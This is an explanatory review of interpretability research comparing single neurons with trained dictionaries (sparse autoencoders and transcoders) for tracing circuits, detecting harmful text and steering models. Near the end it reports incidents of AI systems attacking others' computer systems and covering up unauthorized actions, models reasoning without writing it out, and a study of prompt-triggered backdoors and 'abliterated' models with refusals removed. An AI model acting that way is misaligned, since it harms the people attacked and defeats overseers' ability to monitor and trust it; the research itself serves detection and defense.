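Besides verb agreement, which has only two possible answers, Arora and colleagues traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. This time they attributed the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it.

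That left 257 neurons. The researchers read automated descriptions of them, picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted those into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had earlier used transcoders to find the same six groups in a different model.

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups, all but the "state" group, changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

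One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect by itself. On most of the 50 questions of this kind, changing its activation was enough to make the model's top answer the state instead of the capital. The model still got from Dallas to Texas, for example, but stopped before naming the capital, which isn't quite the same as forgetting a fact.

The example shows that neurons can carry the intermediate steps of a calculation and that a researcher can change the answer by changing those neurons. It is weaker evidence that anyone could work out the calculation by examining the neurons, because the researchers already knew which steps to look for and set aside 234 of the 257 neurons. Some of the labels also fit their neurons only loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

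### Groups of neurons that recur

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did not choose a task in advance. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and math texts. For each passage, they used a gradient to find the five neurons in each layer that most affected the next token. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

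Using the gradient to score neurons is fast but imperfect. Earlier researchers had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that Llama uses for addition. On plain addition problems, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of those 28.

Shilov and colleagues therefore tested each community on new passages. Removing the community had to change the model's predictions substantially, and removing every other MLP neuron in the same layers had to leave the predictions nearly unchanged. They exempted 17 neurons that are important on a large share of all passages. They also checked that removing all the MLP neurons in those layers would change the predictions, because otherwise any community would pass the second test.

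One community consists of six neurons in six layers that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Without them, the most likely next word after "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues measured the change in predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. Across 8,000 passages ending in "an", switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept those six and four of the exempted neurons, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053.

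Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect. The tests used 100 passages and left on only the community and the exempted neurons in those layers. The average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever neuron was removed, but rose to 0.65 without two particular neurons and to 2.20 without three. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it is a real example of the problem with testing neurons one at a time. Other communities fail when a single neuron is removed. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

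The method found thousands of communities, including ones that close parentheses, choose between "is" and "are" after "there", and multiply numbers. At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the new passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Even for these passages, the explanation is partial because it may cover only one layer and leaves the attention blocks unexplained. On 3.3% of passages, a single community accounted for 12 or more layers.

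Most of the communities also do something fairly simple. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the communities found at one setting of the algorithm. About 42% complete common phrases such as "make up", another 20% make a particular word less likely, and under 4% perform retrieval or computation. Communities at that setting explained at most 5.7% of passages. Those that perform retrieval or computation account for 2.9% of the passages that the classified communities explain, or fewer than one in 500 of all passages.

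So far, only 10% of passages have an explanation of this kind, though the true share may well be higher. The method covers only the last token of each passage, so it misses calculations that run across several positions. At each setting, it also assigns a neuron to just one community, though a neuron may take part in many behaviors.

Arora and colleagues at the research organization Transluce acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections between neurons is a bigger obstacle, since even for verb agreement they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They have since built a pipeline that traces circuits and describes groups of neurons automatically, which they say solves much of the problem.

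Even with automation, a more basic gap remains between these results and the behavior that safety researchers most want to understand. Agreement, "Austin" and "an" each involve choosing a single token, and the researchers could say beforehand what a right answer looked like. A model that misleads a user may do so over hundreds of tokens, most of them unremarkable on their own. Each token would have its own circuit, and correctly explaining why the model wrote "are" in the third sentence might not help explain why it was misleading the user.

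## Are trained dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders still needed?

Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. Neurons are already part of the model, whereas researchers have to train an SAE. Training one is therefore worthwhile only if its features reveal something about the model that the neurons don't.

### What an SAE learns to do

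The classic SAE learns to reconstruct an activation vector x as x̂ by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

where fᵢ is the strength of a feature, dᵢ is its direction, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction to prevent a cheat. Otherwise, training could halve every strength and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the sum. A transcoder can use the same loss, except that it tries to match the MLP layer's output instead of its own input.

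The penalty shrinks feature values and sets weak ones to zero. Suppose x contains a single feature with strength s and a direction of length 1. The SAE then minimizes (s − f)² + λf, and the best choice is f = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets a value of 0.8, and one below 0.2 gets a value of 0. Some newer designs avoid the shrinkage by keeping only the k strongest features on each token, but they also discard weak activations.

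The penalty also favors merging concepts that occur together. Two perpendicular features of strength 1 add 2λ to the loss, while one merged feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction and adds √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ. The features an SAE learns therefore depend on how often concepts occur together in its training text, as well as on the model. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to people or whether the model uses it.

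### What large dictionaries found, and their costs

In 2023, it wasn't obvious that SAEs would work on anything bigger than a toy model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE's training data was only text. When the researchers turned this feature up far enough, Claude identified itself as the bridge.

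Later work connected learned features into circuits, including the one for Dallas and Austin that Arora and colleagues recreated with neurons. By July 2025, Anthropic was training transcoders with tens of millions of features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) worried that they would eventually need billions.

Each model needs its own dictionaries, often one for every layer, and even a tiny model's dictionary can take a lot of training. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer trained on about 98 million tokens. They trained its transcoder on 1.64 billion activation vectors, about 17 times the number of tokens.

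SAE reconstructions are also worse than they may sound. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made it predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit of SAE features requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

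A common way of scoring SAEs hides this. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 10 if we replace the activations with zeros and to 2.4 if we replace them with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has "recovered" 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95%. But reducing a model's loss from 2.4 to 2 can take an enormous amount of extra training, so the missing 5% may include much of what makes the model good. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of score when they reported 79% for their SAE.

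SAEs have also done no better than simpler methods in tests of practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether SAE features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Linear probes did better, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features did not beat logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, on a set of 113 classification tasks.

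This tests SAEs fairly as detectors, but it doesn't test their other main use, finding things nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labeled examples of its target, so it can't discover an unexpected concept. Neurons can be used for discovery without labels or a trained dictionary, which makes them a more direct alternative to SAEs than probes are.

### Learned features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the dictionary and neuron approaches overlap more than expected. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Every transcoder feature has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it adds. They called a feature a "neuron feature" when both directions closely matched those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7.

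Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but account for much of its activity. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they are 6% of the features and 58% of all feature activations. At the same relative depth in Gemma 3 27B, they are 37% of the features and 83% of activations. Part of the increase from 6% to 37% occurs because the larger model has more neurons per layer but its transcoder has no more features. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers.

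Features that match single neurons also appear in circuits that researchers had already studied. Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the model's position in a line of text, which it uses to predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear features of this kind in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them followed the activity of a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for features matching the 28 neurons that the model uses for addition. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. In cases like these, researchers could have found much the same thing without a transcoder.

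The remaining features might be where a dictionary earns its cost, if they represent concepts that neurons don't. One check is to train the transcoder again from a different random starting point. If a feature reflects something in the model, it should come back. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with transcoders of five sizes:

| Features in transcoder | Recurring in second run | Recurring features that match a neuron |
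|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

A transcoder about 30 times larger had little more than twice as many recurring features. About 98% of the largest transcoder's million features did not recur, and those that did only slightly outnumber the layer's 20,480 neuron poles.

Many of the other features had changed little in training. Their input directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, while the median for neuron features was close to zero. In an earlier control, annotators found a theme in the top sentences for 82% of random directions in BERT, so a feature that is still partly random could look meaningful without reflecting anything the model does.

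Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether the transcoder responds to small input changes in the same way as the original MLP layer, by comparing their Jacobians. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, its neuron features alone scored about the same, and its other features alone scored only about 0.05.

These results don't justify dismissing features that don't match a single neuron. At the largest size, about half of the recurring features were of this kind, and some may be real combinations of neurons. The features that barely moved may have stayed put more because training was poor than because there was nothing to find. In another type of transcoder, most active features moved a long way, and a substantial number recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what those represent. Their Jacobian test covers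 only tiny changes, so a feature could still matter when a researcher switches it off entirely.

When a transcoder's input directions were initialized at neuron directions, 92% stayed at least moderately aligned with a neuron through training, compared with 11% for a random start. The transcoder initialized at neurons also reached the same loss faster. So the usual random initialization may miss neurons that would have made good features.

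### Matching a layer's output or the model's predictions

Which basis does better depends partly on whether the goal is to reproduce a layer's output or the model's predictions. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures error in the layer's output, and is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for something no better than always giving the average. KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions change when it uses the replacement.

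In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave an FVU above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the pruned layers. With this map, neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence but still had a much higher FVU. Further corrections lowered the FVU without improving the predictions. Transcoders therefore seem to use some of their capacity to reproduce details of a layer's output that hardly affect what the model does.

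Correcting the neurons requires some training, but the correction is small. A map for a stream of 2,560 numbers has about 6.6 million weights per layer, whereas a transcoder with 262,000 features has about 1.3 billion. The performance comparison between neurons and transcoders isn't entirely even, though, because the researchers trained the map partly on KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better. A transcoder tuned in the same way might close some of the gap.

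Some transcoders also have an advantage for tracing circuits. At 10 to 100 active features per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders account for more of a prediction than the same number of neurons, though some other transcoders do not.

Transcoders may have to be too large to be practical for mixture-of-experts models. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so its transcoder would need about 526,000 features, and transcoders for all 40 layers would need 21 million. They conclude that, in practice, researchers shouldn't use transcoders on these models at all.

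### Why learned features still score as more interpretable

Learned features do better than neurons on most tests of how easily people or models can explain a unit. Paulo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had language models write explanations of units and then use them to predict where each unit would be active. SAE features scored well above neurons, even when the researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations. Another study by Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders scored higher than SAEs.

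People seem to have the same preference, at least for images. In *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), Colin and colleagues ran experiments with several hundred participants and found that features learned from whole layers of vision models were easier to interpret than single neurons, especially deep in the network. It is unclear how far this result applies to neurons in language models.

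Shabalin and Piotrowski offer their findings as an explanation of the gap in scores and do not claim to have closed it. Part of the explanation is that a neuron feature is more selective than the neuron it matches. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it typically fires about a third as often, on a subset of the texts that activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on tax law and weakly on contracts, sports rules and recipes. A feature that copies only the strong firings would get a much better score, although it has found nothing new. The neuron would get a similar score if the test ignored its weak firings. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only the very strongest activations, neurons and features did score similarly.

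But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Paulo and colleagues found that neurons still did not match SAEs when only strong activations were kept. Learned features can also combine neurons in useful ways. In the example of the Russian word for "red", no single neuron was specific to the color, but some transcoder features, each combining two to four neurons, responded only to "red".

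Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger test on 1,500 common two-token phrases (bigrams). For each phrase, they chose the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best detected it. The neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 means that every text with the phrase ranks above every text without it. But in the text that activated each unit most, the transcoder feature was firing on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none.

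A high detection score can mislead. A neuron for legal language might separate "supreme court" from nearly all ordinary text without being specific to that phrase. A dictionary is clearly better for finding a unit for one rare phrase. The gap may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, since the best neuron in Gemma 4 26B-A4B fired on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases.

A sufficiently wide dictionary can assign a feature to any common phrase that leaves a recognizable pattern in the activations, even if the model has no separate representation of the phrase and later layers respond only to its parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the original model represents the bigram and color features. Interpretability scores can't resolve this uncertainty, because they measure how well someone can describe a feature's activity, not how the model uses it.

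### Whether superposition in neurons would be worth its cost

The case for dictionaries was strongest when most researchers assumed that MLP neurons were in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that a typical transformer uses something like superposition in its residual stream but doubts that it does so in its neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

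Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, all 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. Each MLP layer has more room because it expands those 4,096 numbers to 14,336.

The other main argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. By a rough calculation, 64 features active in the stream at strength 1, in random directions, would typically shift the reading of any other feature by about √(64/4,096), or 0.125. A simple ReLU neuron could subtract 0.2 from its reading and replace negative results with zero. This would remove most of the noise and still leave a clear response when the neuron's own feature was present.

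If that neuron also served an unrelated feature, it would fire for both. The model would need other neurons to distinguish them, and any mistakes would add noise to the stream for the next layer. Models could in principle correct these errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worth the neurons it would take.

Linsefors thinks models can manage without superposition, even though they seem to know more facts than they have neurons. The invented example of Paris, Lyon and Berlin suggests one way. With a group of neurons for each of 200 countries and another for each of 10 types of question, 210 groups could help answer 2,000 questions, because each group contributes to many answers. This works only when facts share some structure, so it would not help a model memorize a list of phone numbers.

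Linsefors also cites VPD, a method that splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which Linsefors co-wrote, introduced the method. The MLP layers had fewer pieces in use than neurons, whereas one might expect more if those layers computed far more things than they had neurons. But methods of this kind favor explanations with few active pieces, so the count could be low because VPD merged some functions or missed them.

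A toy example that seemed to show neurons computing in superposition is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. A small network appeared to compute 100 functions with just 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its good performance to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. This result doesn't rule out computation in superposition in language models.

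Even if Linsefors is right, individual neurons may not be easy to interpret, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A learned dictionary could still help by finding the right directions, though it would need no more features than there are neurons.

### Interference between weights

Turner, Wu and Batson start from the opposite premise, that each neuron contributes to several features. They mainly study a problem that remains even after someone has found the right features. If features overlap in the residual stream, the connections between them overlap too.

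Suppose a model writes the three features from the earlier example, whose arrows are 120 degrees apart, into their plane and then reads them back out. The connection from each feature to itself is 1, as intended. But the connection between any two different features is the dot product of their arrows, −½, which serves no purpose. Olah and colleagues call these connections "interference weights". In one of their toy models, 100 features share 20 dimensions. Of the resulting 10,000 connections, only the 100 from each feature to itself are intended.

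Turner and colleagues found interference in a trained language model. Their one-layer transformer has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. It correctly predicts the "E" that follows "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token, however, is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so it does little harm.

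A researcher who listed the strongest connections from "IN" would therefore put a meaningless one at the top. Turner and colleagues got better lists when they ranked connections by their effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01.

Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a small, readable model. To write out every connection separately, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, expanding 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections were helpful on average, so tens of millions would remain to interpret in a one-layer model. They suspect that researchers need a better set of units than this one, and they note that several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic. So a trained dictionary did not make even this tiny model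 easy to understand as a whole.

None of this contradicts Linsefors. The path from "IN" to "utions" bypasses the MLP, so it demonstrates interference in the residual stream, where Linsefors expects it. Studying neurons wouldn't avoid this kind of interference, because their outputs also pass through the residual stream. A connection between neurons in different layers could therefore look strong but have no useful effect.

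### What could settle the dispute

Evidence about the residual stream can't decide between the two views, since both predict compression there. A better test would use a neuron that seems to add two unrelated things, such as "violin" and "tax". If the model uses superposition, switching off the neurons that suppress "tax" during a text about an orchestra should make the model more likely to mention taxes. If nothing suppresses "tax" and the model makes no extra mistakes involving it, the apparent mixture may be harmless, or the researcher may have misread the neuron.

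Another test is to shrink the model, since superposition predicts that a network with fewer neurons will have more unrelated concepts per neuron. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones instead represented broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each kind. This favors the view that neurons are not in superposition, but someone would have to repeat the experiment with language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts.

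Better dictionaries could provide evidence that MLP layers represent more features than they have neurons. The evidence would be strong if larger dictionaries kept finding features that recurred in every training run, matched no single neuron and changed the model's behavior as their labels predicted. In Gemma, the number of recurring features rose slowly with the size of the transcoder, which is mild evidence against this possibility. But those transcoders left many features close to their random starting points, so better training might change the result.

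### The labs' priorities

The two best-known industry teams that worked on SAEs have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was shifting from ambitious reverse engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being evaluated as one influence on the decision.

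Lindsey said on 3 December 2026 that the Anthropic team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behavior to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

Lindsey's reasons include real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Another is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These concerns explain why the team wants tools that work soon, but they would be just as urgent if every neuron had a single clear meaning.

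## Neurons as detectors and steering vectors, compared with trained tools

Most tools for immediate safety work need to either change how a model behaves or detect something in its text or activations. Researchers normally train a separate tool for each purpose. A probe learns from labeled examples, and a steering vector usually comes from examples of the wanted behavior. In the first half of their second post, Shone and Dunlap test whether a model's own neurons can do both jobs without extra training or labels.

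### Choosing the neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so most of the work is finding the right ones. Shone and Dunlap use either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose them, based on each neuron's top-activating passages, automated description and J-lens words.

A similarity search typically uses an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. To find neurons for phishing, someone could embed a sentence about phishing, compare it with the embedded description of every neuron, and keep the closest matches. This takes seconds, but searching only the descriptions can miss useful neurons. For example, it would miss the "John" neuron, whose automated description doesn't mention John. A search that included the J-lens words would find it.

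An agent can also notice when a description doesn't fit the passages, but it has far more to read. If each description were 20 tokens long, all of Llama's descriptions would total about 9 million tokens, not counting the passages. The agent would probably need to narrow the list with a search first.

The best neuron for detecting a topic may be a bad choice for steering towards it. A detector has to fire on the right texts, so the passages it fires on and its description matter most, while steering depends on the neuron's output vector. The "John" neuron would probably work well for making Llama write "John", but it would probably be bad at finding passages about the apostle because it also fires on text about password cracking.

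Shabalin and Piotrowski narrowed the list differently when they looked for neurons involved in apparent distress in Gemma 3 27B. They adapted an earlier test in which a user gives the model impossible arithmetic puzzles and keeps rejecting its answers. They then traced which neurons responded to a steering vector for distress, and had Claude Haiku keep the ones that clearly concerned distress or apology. One of these neurons fires on words like "apologies" and promotes "apologize" and related words.

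That neuron would be a poor distress detector, though, because one of its strongest activations is on a sentence apologizing for taking a month. It may well help a distressed model produce its apologies, but a monitor that relied on it would also flag many polite emails.

### From activations to a score

A neuron produces an activation for every token, but a detector must give one score for the whole text. The obvious choices are the maximum activation and the average, which can rank texts differently. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.1, 0.2, 6.0, 0.1 and 0.1 on one five-token text, and 1.5 on every token of another. The first text has the higher maximum (6.0 against 1.5) but the lower average (1.3 against 1.5). The maximum is better for catching one dangerous sentence in a long harmless document, but it is more sensitive than the average to a single stray activation.

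Another option is to measure the share of tokens on which the unit is active. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does this for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most tokens. A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so the same rule would need a cutoff for what counts as active. The "John" neuron's strong activations are all negative, so a detector would have to flip their sign before taking a maximum.

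Researchers often measure a detector with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful texts score 6, 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The AUC doesn't provide a cutoff for flagging texts. Someone without labels can still choose one by running the neuron on ordinary traffic and flagging, say, the top 0.1%. This controls how many texts are flagged, but they won't know how many harmful texts fall below the cutoff.

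### How well neurons detect things

Shone and Dunlap found that their neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A keyword list containing "explosive" flags reports about mining and misses requests written in slang. A similarity search that embeds a whole document can miss one bad sentence because the rest of the document dominates the vector. A neuron responds token by token, and its input, the residual stream, already contains information from earlier in the text.

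Neither search method needs labels, so both are fair baselines. A language model could also judge each text without labeled examples, probably more accurately than one neuron. But that requires running a second model on every text, whereas the first model already computes its neurons' activations as it runs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much a single neuron can detect, using 113 yes-or-no tasks that cover sentiment, factual recall, code, toxicity and other subjects. For each task, they took up to about 1,000 labeled training examples and found the neuron whose average activation differed most between the positive and negative examples. They then fitted a simple classifier to that neuron alone and repeated the procedure with transcoder features.

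Across the eight models the researchers tested, average AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 for neurons and from 0.76 to 0.85 for transcoder features. Neurons had the higher average in every model, by 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B. Both sets of scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers ran each task at every layer and reported the score from the layer that did best on the test examples. They also used labels to pick the neuron, an advantage that Shone and Dunlap's method does without.

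Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that a neuron chosen using labels may only be correlated with the concept, and may represent something else when it fires most strongly. This is hard to see from the AUC. When they compared two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B on detecting common two-word phrases, the AUC was identical, but the passage that most activated the chosen feature contained the right phrase 21.7% of the time for one transcoder and 2.6% for the other.

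Choosing by description reduces this risk, since someone has checked that the neuron seems to be about the right thing. The neuron may still cover only part of the topic. For example, one that fires on instructions for making explosives could miss a question about buying the ingredients. Google DeepMind's linear probes beat SAE features even on unfamiliar text, where you might expect a neuron with the right meaning to hold up better than a trained classifier.

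### When a few labels are available

A trained classifier usually beats neurons chosen without labels, probably mainly because it can combine many weak signals. More signals don't always improve it, though. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compares two probes trained on the same 900 prompts to predict whether a prompt requires the model to use an external tool. One uses 94,720 numbers from the residual stream, and the other is a sparse probe that uses 151 inputs.

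On 2,250 new prompts, the sparse probe had an AUC of 0.934 and the dense one 0.880. The dense probe had scored 0.9998 on its training prompts, so it had mostly memorized them, which is easy with about 105 adjustable weights per example. The sparse probe also did better when the researchers changed the format of the prompts, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.868. The paper claims this advantage only on this benchmark, not over dense probes in general. Still, a small probe on a limited set of neurons is a good middle option between one neuron without labels and a probe on the entire residual stream.

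Which neurons a sparse probe selects is not very informative. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines earlier work that used a sparse probe to find neurons that predict when a model will make things up. On Gemma 3 4B with three question-answering datasets, the probe selected 22 neurons, 19 of which had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with other features the probe could have used. When two neurons carry almost the same signal, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the training data can decide which.

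The researchers tested this by resampling the training data and selecting neurons again, and the selection was only moderately stable. The neurons did contain information about hallucination, so a detector built on them can work well. But there is no good reason to call those 22 *the* hallucination neurons, and switching them off might not stop the behavior, because their near-duplicates could sustain it.

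### Steering with an output vector

To steer with a neuron, a researcher adds a multiple of its output vector w to the residual stream h:

h ← h + c × w

Output vectors differ in length, so the same c is a gentle push for one neuron and a violent one for another. *Neuron Persona Library*, the catalogue of Qwen3-8B's neurons, corrects for this by setting

c = ±α × r / ‖w‖

where r is the median length of the residual stream at that layer and ‖w‖ is the length of the output vector. The added vector then has length α × r. If r is 50 and w has length 2, an α of 0.5 gives c = 12.5 and a push of length 25.

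The steering strength has to be tuned for each neuron. The catalogue starts every neuron at α = 1.25 and, when the reply is incoherent, tries 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5. This took 1,891,603 replies for 884,736 combinations of neuron and sign. Since no combination gets more than three retries, at least 37.9% of combinations must have produced an incoherent reply at the first strength. In a comparison between neurons and trained vectors, both should therefore be tuned with equal care, or the result will partly reflect differences in how well α was tuned.

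Shone and Dunlap report that their neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. This result is stronger than the one for detection. It's also a little surprising, because Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Claude, the next MLP block responded no more strongly to single neurons' output vectors than to random directions. But steering usually adds a larger vector than a neuron does by itself, and an output vector can affect the model's words without going through the next MLP block.

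When a neuron's vector steers as well as a trained one, the significance of the result depends on how the other vector was trained. The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without a behavior from the average on examples with it. Another method adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model gives the wanted replies. Hewitt argues that gradient-trained vectors steer better and do less damage to the quality of the text. Since nobody trained the neuron's vector for steering, matching a gradient-trained vector would be impressive, more so than matching a difference of means.

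Shabalin and Piotrowski also expect neurons to be no better than existing tools for removing a behavior. They say editing the weights of a few distress neurons would be no more effective than orthogonalization, an established method that edits the model's weights so that it can no longer write along a chosen direction.

When no neuron fits the behavior, researchers can build a vector from words instead, as Makwana did with the J-lens. This takes fewer resources than finetuning a model to show the behavior and deriving a vector from that model, but Makwana found that the word-based vectors tended to make the model hallucinate.

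### Keeping or discarding the gate

Adding w at every token bypasses the neuron's gate. Multiplying the neuron's activation instead keeps the gate and strengthens the neuron's effect where it would have fired anyway. But this does nothing where the neuron is inactive, which may be where someone wants the new behavior.

There is some evidence that varying the strength with the context helps. In a widely read experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the math performance of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed its MLP weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit amounts to steering. It adds

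(s · x) × d

where d is a fixed direction, x is the model's current activation vector, and s determines how hard to push. The direction d separates text that gets stuck in repetitive loops from text that doesn't, since looping was a large part of the small model's trouble with math.

This has nearly the same form as a neuron, in which s reads and d writes. When Wang and colleagues trained s and kept d fixed, the edit worked better, so when an edit is applied can matter as well as its direction. Pretraining has already shaped a neuron's gate, but for whatever purpose the neuron normally serves, which may not be the user's.

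### What benchmarks for steering measure

*AxBench* (2025), the best-known comparison of steering methods, mainly found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. A later study, *Steering LLMs?*, reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It also adds a better way of identifying what each SAE feature represents. The method treats each feature as a classifier, measures how well its predictions match the labels on a dataset, and uses the result to name the feature.

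If selection makes this much difference for SAEs, it should for neurons too. A bad result with neurons may mean that the model has no suitable neuron, or only that the agent picked the wrong one. The improved SAE method needs labeled data, so it isn't directly comparable to choosing neurons without labels.

Selection can also make results look too good. Suppose an agent tries 20 neurons that all have a true steering score of 0.70, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 will score about 0.79 on average. The researcher has to test that neuron again on new prompts to get an unbiased score. Scores can also be inflated, less obviously, if the agent sees the test topic's wording or examples from the test set while it is choosing.

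*AxBench* also shows how easy it has become to make labeled examples without collecting or labeling them by hand. It has a language model answer an instruction while working in a given concept, if possible without copying words from the concept's definition. It also tells the model to relate its reply to the concept even if the overall meaning isn't fully coherent. That may be fine for testing whether a method can get a concept into the text, but a company that wants its assistant to be more cautious also needs the assistant to keep making sense.

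The simplest baseline for a steering vector is sometimes a prompt that asks the model for the behavior. If the prompt works, the vector has to offer some other advantage, such as being harder for a user to override.

### Side effects and the backdoor study

The damage from steering is easy to underestimate. In *Ghost Hunt*, a LessWrong post of November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors with steering in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and it would be hard to tell if one of them had also added a backdoor.

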